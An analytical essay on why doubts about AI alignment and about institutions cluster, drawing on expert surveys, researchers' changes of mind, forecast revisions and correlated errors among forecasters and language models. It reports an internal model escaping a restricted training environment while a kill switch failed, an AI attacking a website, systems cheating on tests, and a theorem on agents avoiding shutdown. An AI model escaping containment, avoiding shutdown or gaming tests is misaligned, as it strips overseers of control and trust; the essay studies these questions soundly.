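An example with invented numbers shows how much this can affect a survey. Suppose half of respondents think making a powerful AI safe would take three months longer than just building it, and the other half think it would take 18 months longer. Each person also estimates how long institutions could hold everyone back, and in both halves these estimates are spread evenly from zero to 24 months.

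| | Alignment needs 3 extra months | Alignment needs 18 extra months |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay expected from institutions | 12 months | 12 months |
| Share who think the delay will be long enough | 87.5% | 25% |

The two halves have the same opinion of institutions, so the number of months of delay they expect would have zero correlation with thinking alignment is hard. But answering "no" when asked whether institutions will respond adequately would have a correlation of 0.63 with that belief. A survey that asked both questions could therefore show how much of the pairing comes from the logical link between adequacy and difficulty.

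The same gap can look technical to one person and institutional to another. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of an online chat from September 2021, someone asked Yudkowsky whether his outlook was grim mainly for technical or social reasons. He said technical. He thought that even if a handful of projects or major governments coordinated well, they couldn't align a system powerful enough to protect the world before somebody else built an unaligned one three months or two years later.

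Another participant objected that this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could agree not to build the AI. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't considering a humanity with a collective mind, and that at any remotely plausible level of coordination the problem was technical. He took weak institutions as given and blamed the difficulty of alignment, while someone who took the difficulty as given would blame the institutions. A person who sounds pessimistic about both may have only one belief, that alignment is too hard for the institutions we have.

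How hard alignment is should affect your confidence in institutions, but mostly not the other way around. If you learned that alignment needs three months instead of 18, you should become more hopeful that institutions will cope. But learning that your government had mishandled a pandemic would give you no reason to think neural networks are harder to align.

### Are organisations and AI systems hard to steer for the same reason?

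Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts considered the second explanation in a comment on Heninger's essay. If AGI will arrive by default with little warning, coordination will be hard, because somebody could build it by accident. But that doesn't explain the stronger beliefs that the people and institutions involved are *incapable* of coordinating, or that the world is almost impossible to steer without a superintelligence.

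He thought some of these stronger beliefs could come from the view that aligning things is difficult, whether they are AI systems, institutions or whole civilizations. He accepted a weak version of this view but found the case for strong correlations shaky.

The comparison has some merit, because companies and AI developers can both end up rewarding a measurable stand-in for what they want. A company that pays its staff by the number of sales may get sales that customers regret, and a developer who rewards an AI system for passing tests may get a system that cheats on them.

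Neural networks and institutions differ greatly, however. Developers can run a network millions of times, look inside it and restore an earlier copy, none of which is possible with a parliament. But a parliament consists of people, who mostly already care about human survival. Someone who thinks both are hard to steer for the same reason has to explain why these differences don't matter.

Comparing AI to corporations can also be reassuring. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* that much of the standard argument for extinction would apply to corporations too. They pursue goals that don't quite match humanity's and can do things no individual can, yet they haven't destroyed the world. Someone worried about AI could reply that corporations depend on human workers and think at human speed. That reply may be right, but it also weakens the comparison as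 a reason to worry about AI.

Yudkowsky's own doubts about institutions come from a theory about incentives, not complexity. *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017) generalizes the idea of efficient markets to guess where society will fail to achieve something many people want. It's hard to find an obviously mispriced stock, because anyone who notices the mistake can make money by correcting it. But if nobody who could fix a problem would gain by doing so, even an obvious mistake can last for years. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, whose policies he thought had deprived the country of an enormous amount of growth.

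He reasoned about AI in the same way in the 2021 discussion. Researchers earn status and higher salaries by publishing, although he thinks each publication shortens the time left before AGI. Everyone would be better off if researchers published less, but any one researcher who did so would give up some status and salary.

A theory like this implies that institutions will fail in some places and not in others. Yudkowsky thought that some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread further. He called governments more hopeless than DeepMind and much harder to improve. None of this depends on his arguments about alignment, so his doubts about institutions and about alignment seem to have separate sources.

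Shah is less impressed by theories of how adequate civilization is. When someone suggested that this might be a major crux, he replied that disagreements about how intelligence works seemed far more important, though changing his mind about institutions would also move his P(doom) somewhat. He said a good theory could persuade him, but it would have to predict responses that get little attention, such as seatbelt rules, property taxes and the lack of regulation of knives, as well as famous failures such as the response to Covid-19. This is a reasonable demand, because a theory based only on famous failures will always predict failure.

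His own opinion of institutions isn't high. He called civilization pretty pathetic compared with what it could achieve, while noting that the world still runs mostly smoothly. He expected regulation of AI to help on balance, mainly because it would be hard to do worse than no rules at all. Companies trade speed against safety, and even a badly chosen rule would seldom make them faster. (He made an exception for a military race to build AGI. If he included that, he leaned towards expecting government involvement to do harm, but said this view was very unstable.)

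### People who have only one of the doubts

The three explanations make different predictions about people who doubt institutions but not alignment, or the reverse. They also differ on whether evidence from outside AI, such as a badly handled pandemic, should change someone's view of alignment.

| Explanation | Hard alignment, adequate institutions | Easy alignment, incompetent institutions | After a badly handled pandemic |
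|---|---|---|---|
| Logical link | Rare, because institutions would have to be unusually good | Common, because an easy problem needs little competence | Alignment looks no harder |
| Theory that complex things are hard to steer | Rare, and the person can say why organisations are easier to steer than AI | Rare, and the person can say why AI is easier to steer than organisations | Alignment looks harder |
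| General mood | Rare, and the person has no particular reason | Rare, and the person has no particular reason | Alignment looks harder, and so do unrelated problems |

Some people hold mixed views. One commenter on a forum thread about Covid thought it was really easy to give an AI human values, because it can pick up most of what it needs during general training. They expected simple tricks to work for aligning AI but saw no reason to expect one that would make governments competent at regulating it. Another commenter thought humanity had solved the technical side of Covid brilliantly but still failed for political reasons, and wondered whether the same could happen even if alignment were solved.

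Heninger had a similar reaction to the pandemic. He was surprised that designing a good vaccine took only two days and that public health agencies were so willing to follow political considerations. He concluded that he had been too pessimistic about the science and too optimistic about the agencies. A general mood of optimism or pessimism would have pushed both opinions in the same direction.

Some worries about institutions don't depend on alignment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that society should prepare for a disorienting range of developments even if advanced AI turns out to be aligned, and that it can't always leave these challenges to future AI systems.

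Distrust of institutions can also make people less willing to act on AI risk. *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, an essay from the Brownstone Institute, a think tank critical of Covid restrictions, argues that only governments and international bodies could halt AI, and that their recent record gives little confidence that they would use such power with restraint. Yudkowsky noted in 2021 that Covid had killed 600,000 Americans and that institutions had changed very little in response, so he doubted that an AI disaster would lead to effective action. The essay warns that institutions will do too much, while Yudkowsky expects them to do too little. A survey question about whether institutions will respond badly would count these as the same view.

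It is also easy to find people who have argued about AI for years and who doubt alignment but have hope for institutions. A commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* describes a sizeable group who think no current alignment research is promising and want to buy time for better research later. The commenter expects human intelligence enhancement, and perhaps three to five other technologies likely within 30 years, to make future governance much better. Another writer agreed that humanity could fail at basic challenges but saw a decent chance of a fairly productive response to AI, because early responses to Covid had ranged from very incompetent in the United States to quite competent in Taiwan.

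People who want a long halt to AI development don't necessarily expect one. If you think alignment is nearly hopeless, a halt is the main hope left, so you may campaign for it even if you give it a 5% chance of happening.

Optimism about both institutions and alignment may also rest on a single view. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, treats AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are but perhaps more so, and recommends handling it similarly. That comparison implies that the technical problem is manageable and that familiar institutions can manage it, so if the comparison is wrong, both conclusions could easily be wrong too.

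These examples suggest that mood is not the whole explanation, since nearly everyone in them gives a specific reason for holding one doubt without the other. But people who write comments about an unusual combination of views are especially likely to have reasons for it. Mood could still explain much of why the two doubts go together among people who have never tried to separate the two questions.

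### Forecasts of government action

In the ninth wave of the LEAP survey, experts estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

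This forecast depends on how dangerous people expect AI to be as well as on their confidence in governments, so a middling number needn't mean moderate confidence in governments. Suppose a concerned person gives a 90% chance that some system will be dangerous enough by 2030 to justify a restriction, and a 55% chance that a government would then impose one in time. A sceptic gives 55% and 90% respectively. If neither expects restrictions on safe systems, both will forecast about a 50% chance of a restriction. Doubt about the technology raises the forecast and doubt about institutions lowers it, so the two partly cancel out when people hold both. This may be why forecasts of regulation didn't clearly separate the two groups in the adversarial collaboration.

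Forecasters even drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected an early government restriction took the decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and thought the EU might act first, under powers that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late restriction argued that governments don't need to step in when companies restrain themselves, and usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

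The panel also expected AI to affect institutions. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two until 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also become authoritarian. Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. This argument is another logical link between worries about technology and worries about institutions, but it depends on the speed of AI progress, not on alignment. It also fits poorly with the theory that anything complex is hard to steer, because that theory implies that dictators would struggle to control a society too.

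### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement looked difficult.

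An optimist about institutions can point out that a company noticed a danger and paused for two weeks while its competitors kept going. A pessimist can answer that it paused only after an AI system had attacked a real website. They may agree on all the facts and differ only over how long alignment will take. Two weeks is most of the time we need if making powerful AI safe takes a few extra weeks, but only about 2% of it if the work takes two years.

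Other people doubted OpenAI's motive for the pause. *Slamming on the Brakes* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes online commenters who asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check that it had met its own safety requirements. Some suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Liu also reports that OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. The losses made delay expensive, so the pause is more impressive if it was sincere, but they also gave the company more reason to want an excuse.

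In September, an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and OpenAI paused again. Luo (2026), in *Behind OpenAI's Call to "Hit the Brakes"*, a commentary in the Beijing News, says monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes. But the training run didn't stop automatically as planned, and staff, confused about whether to halt it, took two and a half hours to shut it down by hand. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) put the failure of the company's "kill switch" in its headline.

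This incident supports doubt about both alignment and institutions, because the model got around a restriction and the company failed to follow its own emergency plan. Even someone who thinks the two problems are separate should become more worried about both. If some people follow such incidents closely and others don't, the two doubts will correlate across people even if no logical link, theory of complexity or mood connects them.

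Luo thinks the incidents and warnings are real, but points out that the companies asking everyone to slow down are the ones in the lead, and wants rules that treat all companies alike. At the end of September, OpenAI reportedly scrapped the release of a new model after its researchers raised safety concerns. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), in the small political newsletter Moveable Feed, predicted that the American left would give OpenAI credit for stopping and still conclude that private firms can't govern this technology alone.

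The year's main government action, the June order suspending foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, is just as ambiguous. It came too late to count as a restriction in the LEAP question. It shows that a government can overrule a leading AI company when it wants to. But an order aimed only at foreigners fits fairly well with Yudkowsky's warning in the 2021 discussion that officials might use public fear of AI to argue that their own country should have AGI first.

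## Did researchers who changed their minds after 2022 change the whole bundle?

People who change their minds in public offer a rough test of why the beliefs go together, because their statements over several years can show whether one opinion changed when another did.

If the four beliefs are separate, most people who change their minds should change one belief at a time. Suppose each belief has a 10% chance of changing each year, independently of the others. Among people who change at least one that year, about 85% would change only one, and about 1 in 3,400 would change all four. If the beliefs are logically linked, a change would spread, but only to beliefs that depend on the first one, and the person could explain why. If a general attitude lies behind all four, they should drift together with it. Under strong pressure to be consistent, people would keep the whole set while evidence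 built up, then change most of it at once, and hysteresis would make the new set hard to give up.

### Hinton and Bengio

In spring 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Soon afterwards he estimated five to 20 years, without much confidence. His reasons were technical. Language models seemed to contain far more knowledge than any person has, despite having far fewer connections than a brain, and copies of a model can share what each learns, which people can't do.

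Hinton already held much of the pessimistic bundle before this apparently complete conversion. In a 2015 *New Yorker* article, he said he expected no such AI before 2070. He also said that political systems would use it to terrorize people, and that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. So he doubted both alignment and institutions in 2015, when the danger seemed too distant to matter much. In 2023, he mainly changed his estimate of when such AI would arrive.

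His opinion of companies did get worse at about the same time, for a separate reason. He thought Google had been a careful steward of the technology until Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine and the two companies began to race.

Hinton's later statements show both more worry and more hope. In December 2024 he told the BBC that the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years was 10% to 20%, up from his earlier estimate of 10%. In August 2025 he began promoting a possible solution, giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby. (In 2015 he had named mothers and babies as the exception to his rule about control.) In December 2025 he told CNN he was probably more worried than two years before, because AI had improved faster than he expected at reasoning and at deceiving people. It is hard to explain by a general mood why he became more alarmed about what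 AI can do within months of finding a reason for hope about alignment.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, is a more likely example of a sudden change of mind. In April 2023 he explained why he had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*, Matuschak quotes him citing an "unexpected acceleration" and adding that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier. That July he told the US Senate that human-level AI, which he and others had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within two decades and perhaps within a few years.

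In an essay the following month, Bengio wrote that he had known the arguments about losing control of AI for years without taking them very seriously. He found it hard to accept a conclusion that called into question the value of his own work. This fits the idea of consistency pressure quite well, because he resisted for years and then became worried about timelines, AI systems' goals and alignment within a few months. But the belief that held him back was about his career, and it isn't part of the bundle. His explanation also connects the beliefs logically, since arguments about controlling superhuman AI become much more urgent if it might arrive soon.

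Bengio later became less pessimistic about alignment, which suggests that the change was not hard to reverse. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict things without having aims of its own. He told *Fortune* in January 2026 that this work had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. He hadn't gone back to long timelines. Although he has an obvious reason to believe in a method that his own organisation is developing, his opinion of alignment still moved a long way without the rest of the bundle changing.

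### Hofstadter's other fear

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had been a prominent critic of early language models. In a 2023 interview, he said that seeing his core beliefs collapse was traumatic and that AI would soon eclipse humanity. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes part of the interview. He attributed the change to his surprise that deep thinking could come out of networks in which signals travel in only one direction.

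Several of Hofstadter's beliefs changed together. Once machines seemed able to think, he also concluded that the human mind was less complicated than he had imagined when he wrote his books. But that is a belief about people, and he said little in the interview about whether AI can be aligned or whether governments can control it. He thought AI could conceivably destroy us, but he also feared that it would make us insignificant, which could happen even if it did exactly what its developers intended.

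Hofstadter also kept part of his old scepticism. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him calling it a "deep mistake" to treat language models as reliable authorities on the world. Someone whose opinions all came from a general feeling about AI's power would probably not have combined these views.

It isn't clear when Hofstadter changed his mind. The columnist David Brooks attributed the change to ChatGPT and similar systems in the five years after 2018. But according to the transcript's introduction, Hofstadter had been voicing similar fears in private since at least 2014. His seemingly sudden reversal may have been a worry that grew over a decade and only became public in 2023.

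### People who became less worried

In 2021 the alignment researcher Alex Turner and four colleagues proved that, in a broad class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep one's options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Many people took this as support for the view that AI would seek power. Turner later decided that the theorem was a misleading guide to real systems. It describes agents that pursue a goal perfectly, and he came to think that rewarding a network during training shapes its habits without necessarily making reward its goal.

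In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had reversed the changes such arguments had made to his views and was more optimistic as a result. He changed his mind first about goal-directedness and then about alignment difficulty, and he could explain how the two were connected. He didn't say that AI would progress more slowly or that governments were more competent. He stressed that he wasn't arguing alignment is easy, and he excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Companies now train many of their best models that way, so the essay is a poor guide to how worried he would be about them.

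Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that the chance of an AI catastrophe of this kind is about 1%. Their reasons were that developers can read and adjust every connection in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, and that AI trained on human writing learns human values early. Two months earlier, Belrose had argued that a government-imposed pause would probably backfire, partly because it was unlikely to cover every country. She was hopeful about alignment but doubtful about a major government response. These essays don't describe how their authors' views changed, so they are better evidence that someone can hold some of the bundle's views without the others than of how people give those views up.

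Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter became more worried mainly because they came to expect powerful AI sooner. Turner became less worried because he stopped believing an argument about goals, and his change of mind didn't depend on expecting powerful AI later. If a single attitude were behind both changes, you'd expect the same beliefs to have moved in opposite directions.

### LeCun and the same evidence

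LeCun saw the same language models as Hinton and Bengio and kept his view. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which comes from our evolution as social animals. In 2024 he bluntly dismissed fears of AI threatening humanity as nonsense in the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2025 he left Meta to build systems that learn how the physical world works.

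LeCun thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence by themselves, so by his reasoning ChatGPT's success was weak evidence that such intelligence was near. He has still said it could arrive within about a decade if research on other designs goes well, but he didn't raise his estimate of the danger to match.

LeCun also doesn't hold the full optimistic bundle. He expects advanced AI to pursue goals, and in a 2022 proposal he described a machine with built-in objectives that it couldn't change through learning. He is optimistic because he thinks engineers can choose those objectives well.

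The table summarises the main changes. It leaves out takeoff speed because none of these people gave it as their main reason for changing.

| Person | Timeline | AI's own goals | Alignment | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | Much shorter | No clear change | Already doubtful in 2015 | Less trust in companies |
| Bengio, 2023 | Much shorter | More worried | More worried | No clear change |
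| Bengio, 2025–26 | Still short | Thinks developers can avoid them | Much more hopeful | No clear change |
| Hofstadter, 2023 | Much shorter | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Turner, 2022–24 | No clear change | Less worried | More hopeful | No clear change |
| LeCun, 2019–25 | Somewhat shorter | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Nobody in the table changed the whole bundle. The largest changes were in timelines, which aren't even one of the four beliefs.

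### Why famous converts are weak evidence

Dramatic conversions make better stories, so journalists are more likely to report them. Suppose 100 researchers change one belief and ten change all four, and newspapers report on 2% of the first group and half of the second. Readers would then hear of two small changes and five complete conversions, although small changes are ten times as common. Despite this bias, the best-known conversions were incomplete. But most of these converts were eminent scientists who had been publishing their opinions for decades, and younger researchers may change their minds differently.

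People's accounts of how their own views changed are also unreliable. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman had students discuss school busing with a persuasive member of their group. Many students changed their minds, then remembered their original opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. A researcher who now accepts the full bundle might forget that she used to trust governments. Hinton's 2015 remarks are therefore better evidence of what he believed then than his later recollections are.

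People can find it hard to report even their current opinions. A commenter on an update by Kokotajlo and colleagues compared his forecasts with theirs, then corrected himself after looking at his own numbers. He had said his date for AI that can replace programmers was close to Kokotajlo's, but after more thought, which moved him towards slightly longer timelines, he decided it was closer to Lifland's. He said his views "aren't that stable on reflection". An interviewer might have recorded either version as a change of mind.

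### Forecasters with dated numbers

Forecasters who regularly publish their estimates avoid much of this problem. Kokotajlo has been giving dates for years, although the milestone has varied.

| When | Kokotajlo's median date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2029 | AGI |
| Late 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | AGI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | AI replaces a company's software engineers |
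| August 2026 | End of 2028 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers |
| November 2026 | During 2027 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers |

Kokotajlo attributed the delay in early 2025 mainly to an argument by Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had criticised the early dates in *AI 2027*, notes that all three drifted towards its own later forecasts that year. Kokotajlo and Lifland then "snapped back" in early 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that his date for software engineers alone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

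Kokotajlo moved his dates several years in one direction and then back again, as you'd expect from someone who responds to evidence as it arrives, so these dates don't show hysteresis.

Kokotajlo's worry about alignment seems fairly separate from his timelines, because it stayed roughly the same when they moved. In 2024 he gave a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. When his timelines lengthened the next year, he still regarded making advanced AI act in humanity's interests as an unsolved problem, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, though he thought a later date gave people more time to act. Now that his timelines are shorter again, Lifland and colleagues write that companies are "not on track" to align an AI that could take over their research.

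New evidence is enough to explain the sudden change in November, without consistency pressure. In August, Lifland and colleagues had shortened their timelines only slightly. They then calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. Forecasters should usually change their minds a lot when they see something that unlikely. Most of their simpler extrapolations also pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

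The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, part of a wider shift that Croxton (2026) describes in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Todd had already found that his March 2025 forecasts, which some readers had dismissed as hype, were too slow.

Mowshowitz thinks many of the people who changed their minds were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly their research was speeding up. Strong consistency pressure would produce this pattern of waiting and then changing suddenly. But people can also reasonably discount a company's claims about its own products until an independent evaluator has checked them.

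Less than two weeks after the new forecasts came out, at least one person, Karthik Tadepalli, moved part of the way back. He had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but he grew less comfortable with that position. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the report is evidence about automating AI research and not about what happens after that. People with long timelines often think that before AI can beat experts at everything, it will still need data from other fields that could be slow to collect. Faster progress at Anthropic gives them little reason to change their minds about that. Tadepalli therefore separated two beliefs that many others had revised together.

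### Did shorter timelines bring higher risk estimates?

Across people, AGI timelines and risk estimates seem only weakly related. In one survey that asked about both, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only 0.25 in magnitude, so differences in timelines would account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

An individual who reasons sensibly might also raise her estimate of the risk only modestly. Suppose she accepts the median expert's figures from LEAP's ninth wave (a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid) and raises her probability of rapid progress from 30% to 70%. Her overall estimate should rise from 4.4% to 7.6%. If it rose to 40%, she must have changed her mind about something else, such as how hard AI is to align.

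The increase also depends on the date in the question. A researcher might be sure that superhuman AI will arrive in 2035 and give it a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that same year. If she then moves her forecast for its arrival to 2028, her probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rises from zero to 20%, while her probability of one by 2100 stays at 20%. She may sound much more alarmed, and have good reason to act faster, without having become more pessimistic about alignment or institutions.

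Paul Christiano's latest warnings are hard to interpret for this reason. In 2023 he estimated a 22% chance that AI would eventually take over. In November 2026, as Mowshowitz reports, he predicted very rapid progress and said that AI might take over within six to 12 months. He also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. His timeline clearly shortened. His estimate of the chance of a takeover soon must have risen too, but his estimate of the chance that one ever happens may have risen by less.

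Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He considers losing control of the future that year unlikely but realistically possible.

The new dates are even weaker evidence of how much forecasters trust institutions. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose, so their confidence in governments and companies can't affect the date they give. Without that assumption, greater confidence in institutions could lengthen a forecaster's timeline, because she would think a slowdown more likely. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but that doesn't show that they expect either.

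Beliefs about institutional competence can also move the other way. After the AI incidents of 2026, one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum became more hopeful because companies and officials had paid attention before a catastrophe. The writer still thought developers would probably fail to catch a rogue superintelligence in time. Someone else could take the same incidents as a sign that alignment is harder than it looked, and so become more optimistic about institutions but less optimistic about alignment.

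### The same panelists nine months later

The best evidence on how ordinary expert opinion moves comes from LEAP, which chose its members before anyone knew who would change their mind. In its first wave, in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, members estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used forecaster Nate Silver's scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 one of the century (electricity), 9 one of the millennium (agriculture), and 10 one of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Each member divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an average level for that member.

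The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two rounds, including the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both.

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one point and 11% went down by more than one. Nearly as many people made a large move against the trend as with it. If the changes followed a bell curve, these shares would imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, much larger than the average change in any group. Some of this spread is probably noise, since few people could reproduce their exact answers from nine months before.

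This looks more like gradual drift than sudden conversion. Few people moved far in the 2023 adversarial collaboration either. But someone can change her mind substantially while her average moves little. If she moves 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 10, her average rises by only 0.6, so she counts as having stayed within one point. Many people also changed which level they thought most likely. Among experts, the share who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in the first round and "century" in the second.

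The question measures impact, which could be good or bad. In the same wave, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The public expected the smallest impact and was the least hopeful. If expecting a larger impact automatically led people to adopt the rest of the pessimistic bundle, the public should have been the most hopeful. These are group averages, though, and the Institute didn't report whether the people who raised their impact forecasts became more or less hopeful.

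The panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, so repeating the questions now would be a much stronger test. The most useful ones to repeat would be the ninth wave's questions about catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. Someone who has only shortened her timeline should give rapid progress a higher probability but keep both risk estimates the same. If her estimate of the risk under rapid progress has also risen, she has changed her mind about the danger itself, and the surveyors could ask whether the reason was alignment, institutions or something else.

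## How should bundled expert opinions be counted?

LEAP's panel of 339 experts is large enough to show fairly precisely what experts believe about AI, but it is much less useful for finding out whether those beliefs are right. If a hundred experts formed their views from the same few essays, and the essays share a mistake, most of their survey answers will repeat it.

Some dependence between experts' opinions is normal in any field. Broomell and Budescu explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* that experts tend to see the same data, have similar training, use similar methods and discuss their views with each other.

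### Fifty experts who count as five

Suppose each expert's estimate is the truth plus an error. Errors average out to zero over many questions, each has variance σ², and any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. If we average the estimates of n experts, the variance of the remaining error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m experts with unrelated errors, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent experts who would be as informative as the group:

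m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. With a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.2, 50 experts are equivalent to 50/10.8, or about 4.6, independent experts.

| Experts | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
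| 50 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The effective number of experts never exceeds 1/ρ, however many we add. A ρ of 0.2 is plausible for people, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for the correlation between human forecasters' errors.

At ρ = 0.2, a 51st expert of the same kind adds less than 0.01 to the effective number. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's adds 1, provided we give her about 18% of the weight rather than the 2% she would get in a simple average. Even if her errors had twice the variance, she would add 0.5. So when surveying AI safety researchers, we would usually learn more by adding one well-informed person with a different background than by adding dozens more safety researchers.

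### Agreement is not the same as shared error

Experts' opinions can agree because the experts are right, so we can't estimate ρ from agreement alone. For example, two good weather forecasters will both predict rain on most wet days, even if their rare mistakes are unrelated.

If the truth varies between questions with variance V, the correlation between two experts' answers is

(V + ρσ²) / (V + σ²)

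When V is 9, σ² is 1 and the errors are unrelated, two experts' answers correlate at 0.9. Someone who mistook this for ρ, the correlation between their errors, would count 50 independent experts as 1.1.

The correlation between the beliefs in a bundle also doesn't measure how much people share errors. If everyone in a community gives the same answers, the beliefs can't correlate across people because the answers don't vary, even though everyone makes the same errors.

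We can only measure ρ on questions whose answers we eventually learn. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, used expert panels on such questions and found that agreement among the experts didn't predict how well the panel performed. We can't measure ρ for estimates of P(doom), so any figure is a guess based on other questions.

Forecasters have shared large errors about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that now have answers. On the four about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups had thought it very unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Recruiting more people like them wouldn't have corrected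 this. Across all 38 questions, though, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so many of their other errors canceled out.

### When everyone asks the same AI

Language models are increasingly another source of shared error, because many forecasters can consult the same few models. Spiro had three models from different companies forecast 568 questions that had already resolved, and the models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. By the formula above, the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

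That probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so an unpredictable event gives everyone a similar error. If two people independently guessed 30% or 70% for each of a long series of coin tosses, their errors would correlate at 0.86.

The models were also old, but some newer ones have the same problem. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models. They used a scale on which always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro from the pool lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because other models made similar predictions. Removing Grok 4 lowered it by 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate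 model by itself.

Douven (2026) measured the errors directly in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*. When a statistical method learned weights for 15 models, the size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with the independence of its errors and hardly at all with its accuracy. With only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation just misses statistical significance. The models also couldn't search for information, and the simple average of their answers did worse than answering 50% every time.

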